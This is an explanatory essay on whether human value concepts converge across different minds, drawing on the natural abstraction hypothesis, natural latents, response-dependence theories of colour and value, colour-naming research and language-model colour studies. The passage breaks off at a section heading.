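# Whether human value concepts such as goodness, low impact and happiness converge across different minds

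## What it means for different minds to share a concept

Human languages have words for temperature, trees and electrons, and also for happiness, cruelty, fairness and goodness. People in a distant culture, another social species on Earth or elsewhere, or a computer program might or might not have the same concepts. Whether they would is a question for the philosophy of language and for metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and whether they can be true. Computer scientists have recently taken it up too, because a machine that is to act on human wishes has to represent what those wishes concern.

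Minds that develop independently seem more likely to share a concept of temperature than a concept of happiness. A species on another planet that had never had contact with humans, but that cooked, smelted metal or built engines, would eventually need a concept of the quantity that determines which way heat flows between two bodies and that becomes equal when they stay in contact. Its temperature scale would differ from ours, and perhaps so would the place of temperature in its physics, but it would mostly call the same things hot. Someone who calls a friend happy draws on facts about how the friend feels, what she wants and how her life is going, and perhaps also on a view of what is good for a person. Nothing in the physics of the other planet requires a concept that groups these facts together. The species may well have moods, needs and a word for things going well, but no word that applies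 to the same cases as "happy".

Whether another mind shares a human concept involves three separate questions. Would it form the concept without contact with humans or their records (independent formation)? Could it acquire the concept by studying humans, their behaviour or their texts (learning from observation)? Once it had the concept, would it be motivated by it, for example by treating "this would make her happy" as a reason to act? An anthropologist can learn to apply a foreign taboo without error, yet feel no motivation to follow it and be quite sure that she would never have thought of the category at home. The subject here is formation and learning. Motivation is relevant only where philosophers build it into the meaning of a word, as several do with "good".

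To share a concept, two minds need to have at least roughly the same extension for it, meaning the set of things to which it applies. Their words for it, their definitions and their internal processes can all differ. The research overview *Convergence of abstractions* notes that people mostly agree on "cat" and "pain", but disagree over whether a given colour is blue or green and over how "freedom" applies to a given situation. Some of these disagreements may be mistakes, but others may reflect different goals, in which case there may be no mistake to correct.

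The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous the point that two models of the world can agree in every testable prediction and still have quite different internal structures. This gives some reason to doubt that different minds will share concepts. *Natural Latents* (2025), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, sets ordinary experience against Quine's point. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. They couldn't do that by searching through every possible way of grouping things, so they must have done nearly all the work of finding candidate meanings before hearing the word. Among humans, then, concepts converge a great deal. But humans have the same kind of brain and body, so the example doesn't show how much of the convergence comes from the world and how much from the brain.

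Whether different minds converge on the same concepts matters most for value-laden concepts, which can't be applied correctly without detailed information about what humans want or care about. Some writers argue that the boundaries of these concepts are too complicated for an outsider to find without help. The best-developed argument for convergence starts with physical systems such as gases and gears, which are far removed from values.

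### The natural abstraction hypothesis

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) uses "abstraction" to mean a summary that discards most of a system's detail and keeps what matters for predicting things elsewhere. The paper generalises from physical examples. A gear consists of an enormous number of atoms, but an engineer needs only the angle through which it has turned to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. A resistor has a complex microscopic state, but the rest of the circuit responds only to the relation between its voltage and its current. Billions of things might conceivably affect the speed of a sled on a slope, but experimenters who hold perhaps a dozen of them fixed get the same speed every time. A natural abstraction is one so useful for prediction that a wide range of minds should come to use it.

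The hypothesis has three parts. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information that is relevant far from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. Human-compatibility is the claim that these are the summaries people use in everyday thought and language.

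Part of the argument for abstractability is physical. The molecules of a gas in a box keep colliding, and each collision magnifies an observer's uncertainty about their positions and speeds. Before long the observer knows only the quantities that collisions leave unchanged, which are the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. *The Plan*, Wentworth's yearly account of the research (2025), adds that this is equally true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, since any real observer starts with some uncertainty and the collisions magnify it. Even someone who cared only about where one particular molecule would be in a minute would have no better information for predicting it than those three quantities.

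Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims and convergence as a more mathematical one. In 2021 he proposed a kind of experiment for each. Researchers would test abstractability by simulating a realistic system in detail and measuring how much information about one part reaches distant parts. They would test human-compatibility by checking whether that information corresponds to anything a person would recognise, such as an object or a familiar property. They would test convergence by training a learning system in an artificial world whose abstractions they already knew, then looking for those abstractions inside the system. Wentworth wrote that the tools for such tests did not yet exist, because the obvious calculations were far too large to carry out.

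The three claims can fail separately, and for value words the most vulnerable claim is human-compatibility. Even if every capable mind finds the energy of a gas and the angle of a gear, human vocabulary might still contain many words that people use for purposes other than prediction, such as praising, consoling, blaming or bargaining. Other minds have a reason to share "temperature" because it helps them make predictions, but they have that reason to share "cruel" only if they have cruel creatures to predict, and perhaps not even then, if a different category would predict those creatures better.

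How much convergence the hypothesis predicts also depends on the version. The survey *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) describes John Maxwell's distinction between two versions. The unique abstraction hypothesis says that there is one definitive set of natural abstractions, which humans and machines will both end up with. The useful abstraction hypothesis says that only a limited number of abstractions are good for prediction, few enough that a mind that learns a wide range of them will probably learn the human ones.

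Differences between cultures are evidence against uniqueness. Polynesian sailors navigated with concepts that a modern sailor would struggle to follow, and they would have found modern charts and bearings just as puzzling. The survey treats this as evidence against the strong version, because two human cultures are much more alike than a human and a machine. The useful version is largely compatible with these differences. Both groups of sailors may have drawn on the same set of concepts, determined by the sea and the stars, and chosen the ones that suited their tools and purposes. Wentworth commented on the survey that people who have never encountered snow probably have no concept of it, but would see at once that it was a distinct kind of thing if someone took them to a snowy place.

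The snow example makes it plausible that people can pick up a concept quickly once they encounter the right things, which is a weaker claim than that minds form the concept independently. The example also involves only humans. If the weaker claim held for other minds and for value concepts, an outsider who lived among humans would have a reasonable chance of learning "happy" or "fair", but it would not follow that the outsider already had those concepts.

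### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell have since turned part of the hypothesis into a theorem. The theorem concerns latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that a model uses to explain observations. The bias of a coin is one, since people see heads and tails but not the bias itself.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same surroundings. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of those surroundings, such as two well-separated portions of a gas. Alice and Bob each explain what they see with a latent variable of their own. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent over X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions.

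Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation means that someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. Real cases satisfy redundancy only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell relax it to H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for each part, where H is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after someone has examined the part, and ε is a small number. Their standard example is temperature. In a gas at equilibrium, every sizeable portion yields the same temperature (redundancy). Given that temperature, the detailed motions in one portion are independent of those in a distant one (mediation).

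The theorem gives the condition under which Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could in principle calculate hers. It assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to what they observe in X₁ and X₂, that they divide the observations into those two parts in the same way, and that each agent's latent satisfies mediation, meaning that it accounts for every connection between the parts. Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain, whatever variable Bob chooses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

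Bob's variable mediates between the two parts, X₁ and X₂, so any information they share must pass through it. If each part alone determines Alice's variable, then her variable is shared information, and Bob's variable must determine it too. For the converse, suppose Bob takes the whole of X₁ as his latent variable, which is allowed because X₁ trivially accounts for its own connection with X₂. Alice's guarantee that Bob's variable determines hers must cover this case, so X₁ must determine her variable. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so X₂ must determine it as well, and together these requirements are the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each can calculate the other's variable, so the two variables carry the same information.

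For example, suppose a coin with an unknown chance p of landing heads is flipped 1,000 times. One observer sees the first 500 flips and another sees the last 500. Each estimates p by the proportion of heads, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/500), which is at most about 0.02. If p is 0.6 and the observers count 305 and 292 heads, their estimates are 0.61 and 0.584. Redundancy here means that the two observers arrive at the same variable, and nearly the same value for it, even though they saw none of the same flips.

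The first observer's predictions about the flips she missed illustrate mediation. If she starts by treating every bias as equally likely, then before seeing any flips she considers every count from 0 to 500 heads equally likely in the half she will miss. After seeing 305 heads in her own half, she expects about 305 in the other, give or take 15. If she then learns that p is exactly 0.6, she expects 300, give or take 11, and her own 500 flips no longer help her predict the rest.

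Whether the bias is redundant depends on the size of the pieces. A single flip gives very little information about the bias, so the bias is far from redundant across single flips. Wentworth and Lorell similarly get a much better result for 1,000 die rolls by treating them as two blocks of 500. They also calculate an example with a cruder variable, the median of 1,000 coin flips, which in effect records whether heads or tails came up more often. After a second batch of 1,000 flips from the same coin, the average remaining uncertainty about the first batch's median is 0.058 bits, nearly all of it due to coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, the bias therefore determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

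Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that can be determined from either of two parts alone and that, once known, makes the parts independent. Many related things don't meet this requirement. Two sisters' heights are related because they share parents, but neither height is enough to work out what the two of them inherited. Someone can still use "family tallness" to predict one sister's height from the other's, but without the guarantee that a natural latent provides.

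The guarantee is also weaker than convergence in the everyday sense, because it doesn't show that minds will actually use natural latents. The perverse Bob, who carries around all of X₁, can calculate the temperature but may never do so. Wentworth and Lorell offer two considerations for the further claim that minds will use them. They describe these as intuitive, and both seem reasonable, though neither is a theorem. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system with limited capacity to pass information along should tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that is redundant, so a system that must not depend on any one input should tend to track it.

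The assumption that both minds agree on observables matters a great deal for value concepts. Gases are everywhere, so a mind on the other side of the galaxy has its own X₁ and X₂ from which to extract a temperature. If happiness is a natural latent, it is one over pieces of human life, such as what a person says on Monday, how she looks on Tuesday and what she plans for the summer. A mind that has never encountered people has no probabilities for such things, so it cannot agree with us about them. The theorem could therefore support the claim that a good observer of humans would learn the concept of happiness, but not the claim that a mind that has never encountered people would already have it. Even the claim about the observer requires showing that happiness meets the two conditions, and Wentworth and Lorell's examples are limited to gases, dice, coins and abstract random processes.

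Others have doubted whether this line of research gets far. In *Natural Abstractions*, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023) separated the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that a particular mathematical account, based on redundant information, describes them. They proved some of the results formally and criticised the programme's progress and methods. Nate Soares wrote in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* that the technical ideas had not impressed him. One difficulty raised in the discussion of his review was extending exact results to approximate cases, which the 2025 theorems do cover. Much remains open even on Wentworth's own account. In *The Plan*, he counts natural latents as the first rigorous piece of a theory of abstraction, but says they show what information passes between parts of the world and much less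 about how a mind will represent it.

### Human values and the things they concern

Wentworth distinguishes human values from their inputs, the things humans care about, and thinks readers of his work have missed the difference. People care about trees, cars and other people, but not directly about the quantum states that make them up. The 2021 survey had credited him with a probability of about 70% that a broad class of systems, trained to predict, would end up with a simple representation of human values. He corrected this in his comment on *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, saying he thought it likely that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions. His 70% had been for that claim and the hypothesis itself both being true, and he now raised it to 85% or more. He was less certain whether human values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because they differ so widely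 across large cultural gaps.

For example, another mind may well have concepts of trees, people and felling, and so understand everything that happens when a company clears a forest. It could still have no concept that matches what the neighbours call a loss.

Other examples are harder to classify as either inputs to human values or values themselves. In the same discussion, someone offered liberty as an input, on the grounds that people share the concept and differ over why it matters and how far to trade it off against other things. But people also differ over what counts as liberty, often because of what they value. Happiness is an input in the sense that humans plainly care about it, but deciding whether someone is happy may already require a judgement about what makes a life go well. So Wentworth's 85% doesn't necessarily apply to happiness or fairness, and neither does his doubt about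 values as a whole.

The survey gives arguments for and against human values being a natural abstraction. Evolution produced human values as a collection of rules of thumb that happened to help with survival and reproduction, and it would be surprising if such a collection had a short description. But evolution produced trees just as haphazardly, and "tree" still seems to be a natural abstraction. A defender of convergence can then treat values as a property of humans, much as a branching pattern is a property of trees. The survey concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because human values seem hard to infer from behaviour without the inside view that only humans have. It also cites Wentworth's rough test, by which a concept is probably natural if people can usually tell what someone means by it from a few examples, without a formal definition. Values do fairly well on this test, at least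 within one culture, but the test involves only humans, so it is poor evidence about whether other minds would share these concepts.

In a comment on Wentworth's essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of AI, wrote that he would not be surprised if an artificial mind had distinct thoughts about electrons, as humans do. He expected less overlap for concepts tied to action, and much less for what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on facts about the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". How easy a problem is to understand depends on the mind working on it, so a machine that never experiences effort might sort problems differently. He regards human values as heavily reflective, so he expects much less overlap there.

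Another participant in that discussion accepted part of this and suggested that any mind that wants to predict humans may need the concept "easy for a human to understand". Such a mind would have the concept as part of its model of humans, but might never use it as humans do, to sort its own problems. It would have learned the concept from observation without forming it independently.

Such learning may require a good deal of modelling. The essay *The AI is the model* borrows from biology the term *umwelt*, the world as a particular creature perceives it. A tick's umwelt contains things to climb, warm mammals that it detects by smell and body heat, and little else. To learn what a person values, a machine also has to model that person's umwelt. It needs a concept of the gym, for instance, because the person's plans and wishes refer to the gym.

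### Whether abstractions depend on sensors and purposes

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* criticizes the hypothesis more broadly. It argues that when two systems converge on the same abstractions, they do so almost entirely because the systems are similar, and that the world contributes very little. It discusses four ways in which the systems would have to be alike.

The concepts a system forms depend on its sensors, its surroundings and its constraints. If two otherwise identical systems watch the same scene, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one, only the first will form a concept of blue. Similarly, an islander who has never seen a laptop has no concept of one. To illustrate constraints, in an imaginary game a player moves a cursor around a grid of six by six pixels and can switch each pixel between black and white. The score is the number of black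 pixels in the top half plus the number of white pixels in the bottom half. A program with unlimited memory can play perfectly from a list of 36 separate rules, one for each pixel. A program under pressure to be short would do better to group the pixels into "top half" and "bottom half", an abstraction the first program lacks even though both play the same game.

The fourth respect, purpose, bears most directly on values. A second player faces the same pressure for short programs but is scored differently, and wants a white outer rim and a black four-by-four square in the middle. This player should form the concepts "rim" and "middle" and have no use for "top half". The essay presents these outcomes as expectations; nobody had run the game. It concludes that the hypothesis, once it allows for all four conditions, comes close to the claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

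In the comments, Wentworth agreed that the surroundings must be mostly the same but rejected the other three requirements. Humans cannot see infrared, ultraviolet, microwaves or radio waves, yet all of these became useful concepts as human science improved. He argued that different sensors therefore delay convergence and raise the level of ability it requires, but do not prevent it. If systems with different constraints and purposes failed to converge, he said, that would be one of the standard ways to refute the hypothesis, provided that those constraints and purposes reward general-purpose ability and the systems actually acquire it. In his view, any given environment offers a discrete set of natural abstractions. Weaker or more specialised minds use different subsets of it, and very capable ones can use nearly all of it. A mind could do without these abstractions by simulating everything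 at the lowest level, but this would take an enormous amount of computation or data.

This reply is strong for infrared, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test at present, because a defender can blame any failure to converge on a lack of general ability. The claim that abstractions are discrete is still testable. If it is true, weaker minds should differ in which abstractions they have, but researchers should not find a continuum of slightly different abstractions.

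The sharpest disagreement is over the honeybee dance, which tells other bees where to find nectar and which humans have learned to read. A defender of the hypothesis can call this convergence between two very different minds. *Abstractions are not Natural* anticipates this argument and objects that humans learned to read the dance only because some of them cared about understanding bees and studied them for years, which is hardly what "naturally converge" suggests. A commenter answered with a version of the pixel game in which both players share one board. The player who cares about top and bottom then has to predict what the other will do, so it now needs the concepts "rim" and "middle" too.

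Both sides seem right about different questions. The player who wants a black top half would never have thought of the rim on its own, but it soon learns the concept when a rival keeps painting the rim. Similarly, an outside observer might never think of human values on its own but learn them from how humans act. How soon it learned them would depend on how much it needed to predict humans and how complicated the human categories are.

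A commenter on *The Plan* accepts natural abstractions in general but makes an exception for those that depend on the architecture of the mind that has them, such as "love", "humor" and probably "consciousness". Wentworth's answer about infrared is harder to apply to these concepts. An infrared detector works whatever kind of mind built it, but the only way anyone has to detect what humans find funny is to try it on a human audience. A mind without a human sense of humour would have to study such an audience, or build a working model of one, to find the concept's boundary.

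## Colour: a concept shaped by human perception

Red is philosophers' standard example of a concept that depends on its users. It depends on human eyes much as "funny" depends on a human sense of humour, but physiologists understand eyes far better than humour, so they can identify which facts about humans determine what counts as red. Researchers have also tested whether people and machines without normal colour vision can still learn the concept.

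Light that reaches the eye has some amount of energy at each wavelength between about 400 and 700 nanometres, so a full description of it would be a long list of numbers. The human retina reduces the list to three. Colour vision uses three types of receptor cell, called cones, which are most sensitive to short, medium and long wavelengths respectively. A cone signals only how strongly it is responding, so a dim light at a wavelength it is very sensitive to has the same effect on it as a brighter light at a wavelength it is less sensitive to. Suppose a surface reflects a fraction R(λ) of the light E(λ) that falls on it at each wavelength λ. The response of the long-wavelength cones is then

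L = ∫ E(λ) R(λ) l(λ) dλ

where l(λ) is their sensitivity at each wavelength. The other two types produce responses M and S in the same way, with their own sensitivities. The eye passes on nothing else about the spectrum.

Many different spectra produce the same three cone responses, and vision scientists call such spectra metamers. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a pure yellow light excites the long-wavelength cones by 9 units and the medium-wavelength cones by 5. One unit of green light excites the same two types by 8 and 10, one unit of deep red light excites them by 1 and 0, and none of the three lights affects the short-wavelength cones. Half a unit of green and five units of red together give 4 + 5 = 9 for the long-wavelength cones and 5 + 0 = 5 for the medium ones. The mixture contains no light at the yellow wavelength, yet nobody with normal vision can tell it from the pure yellow.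 Television and phone screens rely on this, since most produce every colour from just three kinds of light.

An animal with an extra receptor, sensitive only to wavelengths near the pure yellow, could tell the two lights apart. Many birds have four types of cone, one of them sensitive to violet or ultraviolet, and can distinguish surfaces that look identical to humans. Honeybees have three types of receptor, as humans do, but theirs respond best to ultraviolet, blue and green, and only weakly to red. Dogs have two types of cone and confuse many reds and greens. These animals would each sort the same objects by colour differently, and none of them would be wrong.

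What red things have in common therefore depends partly on human eyes. The grouping is not arbitrary, though, because exact metamers are uncommon among natural surfaces and most things that people call red reflect more long-wavelength light than short. A visiting physicist with different eyes could identify red things fairly well using the rule "reflects mostly long wavelengths", and would make mistakes mainly at the borders with orange, pink and brown. Wentworth points out that humans discovered infrared without being able to see it, which suggests that the visitor would have the concept of wavelength. But this gives no reason to think that she would draw the line between red and orange where English speakers do.

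### The formula for red and its extension to value

A response-dependent concept is one defined partly by the responses that things produce in certain observers. Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, credits the term to Mark Johnston, who introduced it in 1989 for concepts that satisfy a formula of roughly this kind:

x is red if and only if x looks red to normal humans in normal conditions.

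The formula concerns how x *would* look under normal conditions, so a tomato in a closed fridge is still red, and a white wall under a red lamp is not. "Normal conditions" must be described independently, for example as daylight, because the formula would be trivially true if the phrase meant whatever conditions make red things look red.

Philosophers disagree over what redness is if the formula holds. On one view it is the disposition to look red to people. Johnston himself raised a difficulty for this view. We ordinarily say that a tomato looks red because it is red, but this no longer seems to explain anything if being red just is being disposed to look red. Pettit prefers to say that "red" may refer to a physical property, such as a pattern of reflectance, and that human visual impressions explain only why the word came to refer to that property. Byrne and Hilbert, in *Are Colors Secondary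 Qualities?*, also reject the dispositional view, which they trace to a mistaken picture of perception. This dispute has limited bearing on the question of convergence, because on either view a mind without human eyes could measure the property but would have no reason of its own to single it out.

David Hume compared vice and virtue to colours in the eighteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Color* (1997) recounts that the physics of his time treated sounds, colours, heat and cold as perceptions in the mind and not qualities of objects. Hume thought the same of vice, and wrote that anyone who calls an action vicious means only that they "have a feeling or sentiment of blame from the contemplation of it" (quoted in the encyclopedia's *Moral Sentimentalism*).

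Heat turned out differently from the other items on Hume's list. Physicists later found that the feeling of heat roughly tracks temperature, a single quantity that any advanced science would need, but they found no comparable quantity behind looking red. So even if moral concepts begin with human feelings, those feelings could track something other minds would also find. Someone who compares values to colours has to argue that values are like red in this respect, not like heat.

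In the 1980s John McDowell and David Wiggins compared values to colours to defend the reality of values. McDowell's *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985) replies to J. L. Mackie, who held that objective values would have to be very strange, because merely recognising one would give a person a reason to pursue it. "Secondary qualities" is the traditional name for colours, sounds, tastes and smells, as opposed to primary qualities such as shape and mass. McDowell argued that colours depend on human sensibility in general but not on any particular experience, since a tomato stays red when nobody is looking. On this view, cruelty and kindness could be real in the same way.

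McDowell also insisted that a valuable thing *merits* a response, whereas a red thing merely elicits one. McCauley (2007) explains in *Red, Riotous and Wrong* that Wiggins made a similar point about humour. People who disagree over whether something is really funny can give each other reasons, and they can say more about the funny than that it makes people laugh. Their perceptions and responses also refine each other over time.

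Other response-dependent theories of value don't use the idea of merit. In Smith, Lewis and Johnston's symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis proposed that values are exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. Lewis lists the questions this raises, including who "we" are. This could be all humans, one culture or just the speaker, and the wider the group, the less certain it is that its members would all value the same things even in ideal conditions. According to Smith, a theory of this kind need not depend on a close analogy with colour.

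### If human responses changed

Simon Blackburn thinks the analogy with colour fails. Macdonald (2015) notes in *What is Colour?* that Blackburn takes judgements about colour to describe objects and moral judgements to express sentiments. In *Errors and the Phenomenology of Value*, Blackburn (1985) asked what would follow if human responses changed. If everything that now looks blue came to look red to everyone, that would, in his view, amount to the world no longer containing blue things. But if everyone came to think it permissible to mistreat animals, it would still be impermissible, and people would have become worse.

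One answer is to tie the formula to humans as they actually are. Philosophers call this the rigid version, as opposed to the flexible one:

Flexible: in any possible situation, x is red if and only if x would look red to humans as they are in that situation.

Rigid: in any possible situation, x is red if and only if x would look red to humans as they actually are.

Suppose everyone's cones changed so that ripe tomatoes looked grey. On the flexible version, the tomatoes would no longer be red, while on the rigid version they would still be red, although nobody could see it. On the rigid version of the formula for value, mistreating animals would likewise still be wrong in Blackburn's imagined future, because humans as they actually are disapprove of it. This is the verdict he wanted about cruelty, but it removes the contrast with colour, since both colour and value now stay the same when human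 responses change.

On the rigid version, however, the people of the imagined future could tie their own word "wrong" to their own responses. They would then be right to say that mistreating animals is not "wrong", and we would be right to say that it is, because the two words would have different extensions. Yet most people would want to say that the two groups disagree. Opponents of response-dependent accounts press this objection with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth.

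McDowell's defence combines the rigid version with the idea of merit. *Values vs. secondary qualities* (López de Sa, 2006) argued that the analogy could vindicate realism about values or answer Mackie, but not both. *Response to Dan López de Sa* (McDowell, 2006) replied that "humans as they are" has to include whatever capacities people need to recognise values. People who stopped minding cruelty would have lost such a capacity, and cruelty would still merit the response they no longer had. McDowell also denied that humans as they are already have everything right about value, since our understanding of it is still developing.

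This is a good answer to Blackburn's example, but it makes value much less like colour. A physiologist can find out what looks red to humans by measuring human responses alone. Measuring responses to cruelty doesn't settle which responses it merits, because people can all respond wrongly. An outsider would have to learn how humans tell merited responses from unmerited ones, and humans disagree about that too. Blackburn had also noted that scientists have studied in detail the mechanism by which people detect colours, but know of no such mechanism for detecting values.

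Elijah Millgram's objection, which McCauley discusses, shows how much the analogy between colour and value depends on the idea of merit. People accept that a very funny joke is no longer funny by the hundredth telling. If evil depended on human responses in the same way, a hundredth genocide would be less evil than the first, because people would have become used to genocide. McCauley replies that defenders of the analogy appeal to the responses of a virtuous person, which do not fade, rather than to whatever reactions people happen to have. They also doubt that moral situations repeat themselves as jokes do. The reply works, but it means that an outsider needs to know who counts as virtuous before using human responses as a guide.

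### How far humans agree on colour names

Everyone with normal colour vision has the same three types of cone, so colour words are a good test of how much agreement shared perception produces. In a 1969 survey of 20 languages, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay argued that basic colour terms in all languages draw on the same eleven categories, which English calls white, black, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, grey, orange, purple and pink.

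The larger World Color Survey followed between 1976 and 1980, with William Merrifield as a collaborator. *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* reports that the survey covered 110 unwritten languages spoken in small, non-industrial societies, with an average of 24 speakers of each. Each speaker named the colours of 330 chips, one at a time, in a fixed random order. Ten were black, white or grey, and the other 320 covered forty hues at eight levels of lightness.

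Languages differ in how many basic colour terms they have and in where they draw some of the boundaries between colours. According to *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, Zuni, a language of New Mexico, has one word for both yellow and orange. Berinmo, spoken in Papua New Guinea, has one term for most of what English speakers call green and blue, and another that covers parts of green, yellow and orange. But *Comparing Distributions of Color Words* notes Berlin and Kay's finding that the boundaries tend to fall in roughly the same places across languages.

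In 2003, Kay and Terry Regier tested whether this resemblance could be a coincidence. They calculated the centre of each term's range in each language and measured how closely the centres from different languages clustered. They then rotated each language's whole set of terms around the circle of hues by a random amount and measured the clustering again. The real centres clustered more closely than those in any of 1,000 randomised versions.

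Even so, members of a single community may not share a set of colour words. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (Lindsey, Brown and colleagues, 2016) reports a study of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Hadza speakers gave no colour name for many of the tiles they saw, and agreed little on the names for most of the rest. The researchers did find early forms of familiar colour categories in how individual speakers used their terms. Having similar eyes gives people similar impressions of which colours are alike, but doesn't by itself give everyone the same colour words.

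Regier, Kay and Naveen Khetarpal proposed in 2007 that languages divide up the colours efficiently. They gave each possible set of categories a score:

W = Σ sim(x, y) over pairs in the same category + Σ [1 − sim(x, y)] over pairs in different categories

Here sim(x, y) is how similar two chips look to people, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is high when chips with the same name look alike and chips with different names look different. A computer search for the highest-scoring ways to divide the chips into three, four, five or six categories produced maps resembling those of some actual languages. For most languages in the World Color Survey, rotating the categories around the hue circle lowered the score. But with eleven categories, *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* found that the criterion matched actual languages poorly, which suggests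 that other factors shape larger vocabularies.

Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues developed the idea further in *Efficient Compression in Color Naming and Its Evolution* (2018). More and finer terms let a listener work out more accurately which colour the speaker means, but they also make the vocabulary more complex. The researchers measured this complexity in bits and calculated the greatest accuracy possible at each level of it. They found that the 110 languages of the survey, and English, all came close to this limit. On this account, the languages differ largely in how complex, and therefore how accurate, their colour vocabularies are. *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* reports that very simple programs that learn by adjusting their behaviour to earn more reward can also arrive at nearly optimal divisions.

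These results support convergence among minds that have human colour vision and need to talk about colours. They don't extend to minds with other kinds of colour vision, because the calculations use a space in which the distance between two colours represents how different they look to humans. If honeybees had a language, the same pressure for efficiency would lead them to divide up a different space. Red is a convergent abstraction, a concept that learners share because they face similar pressures and data, and might not share if these changed.

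### Learning colour without seeing it

An outsider could learn to apply "red" by building a model of the human eye. In the 1920s two British researchers, W. D. Wright and John Guild, asked a total of 17 people to match coloured lights by mixing three others. In 1931 an international commission used their results to define a "standard observer", a set of three curves showing how human vision weights each wavelength. An instrument that measures a spectrum and applies these curves can predict which surfaces will match for a typical person. If it also has a record of which colours people call "red", it can apply the word almost as they do. A model of human vision good enough for this purpose is therefore small and easy to build, but nobody has produced anything comparable for "cruel" or "fair".

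People who have been blind from birth learn about colour mainly from what others say. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who had been blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people did.

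In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 people who had been blind from birth, and two groups of sighted people, to sort and order animals by appearance. The blind and sighted participants agreed substantially about size, shape and skin texture, and least about colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to describe in words, so the blind participants had evidently not just memorised descriptions. They seemed to infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives, which works better for texture than for colour.

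In a 2021 study, Bedny's group found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to be more alike in colour than two cars, and gave similar explanations. This held even for invented objects, which participants could not have heard about before. Blind people had learned what colour depends on and what it is for, without always learning which things have which colour. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables, but did not use colour to sort them.

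A person can have much of the concept of red without being able to apply it to an unfamiliar object. A blind shopper who understands how red relates to orange, ripeness and danger still needs a friend or an instrument to find out whether a particular shirt is red.

Language models trained only on text are another test of how much an outsider can learn from human records. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared models' internal representations of colour words with a space based on human colour perception. The two were significantly similar in structure, and the match was better on average for warm colours than for cool ones.

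Later studies questioned the models directly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) explains the method, which comes from psychology. Researchers ask for similarity ratings for many pairs of colours, then use the ratings to construct a map. Human ratings produce the colour wheel. The map is only an approximation because, as the psychologist Amos Tversky argued, human similarity judgements don't always behave like distances.

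Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024) used this method with several GPT models in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. The models' ratings correlated with human ratings for all six kinds of sensation, and their colour ratings reproduced the colour wheel. GPT-4 had been trained on images as well as text, but this did not give it a consistent advantage specific to visual judgements. GPT-4 also reproduced differences between English and Russian colour naming. These models are several generations old, but many newer ones also learn from images, which makes them a worse test of what models can learn from text alone.

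The results show that people's descriptions of colour contain a good deal of the structure of human colour experience, and that a system without eyes can extract it. They are not evidence that such a system would form the concept independently, because the text came from people who already categorised colours using human vision. The way researchers present the colours can also give the system some of this structure. Web colour codes, for example, specify amounts of red, green and blue light, and engineers chose those three lights to suit human cones.

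## Cruelty and courage: whether an outsider could learn to apply them

People use "cruel" and "courageous" both to describe and to evaluate. Philosophers call such concepts thick. Thin concepts, such as good, bad and wrong, evaluate while describing very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that someone who calls an act bad says almost nothing else about it, whereas an act can count as selfish only if the agent gives herself a certain priority over others. Similarly, courage involves facing danger, and cruelty has something to do with suffering.

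An outsider could start from this descriptive content. A species that had never met humans, but had goals and faced dangers, would have a reason to distinguish individuals who press on despite danger from those who run away, because the difference helps predict what they will do next. The human concept of courage is narrower. People hesitate to call a man courageous for risking his life to win a small bet, and they argue about whether a bank robber can be courageous. So the species might independently form a similar concept with a different boundary. With red, a small model of the human eye is enough to correct such a mismatch. John McDowell argued that with value concepts, an outsider who avoids evaluation may have no way to correct it.

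### McDowell's outsider

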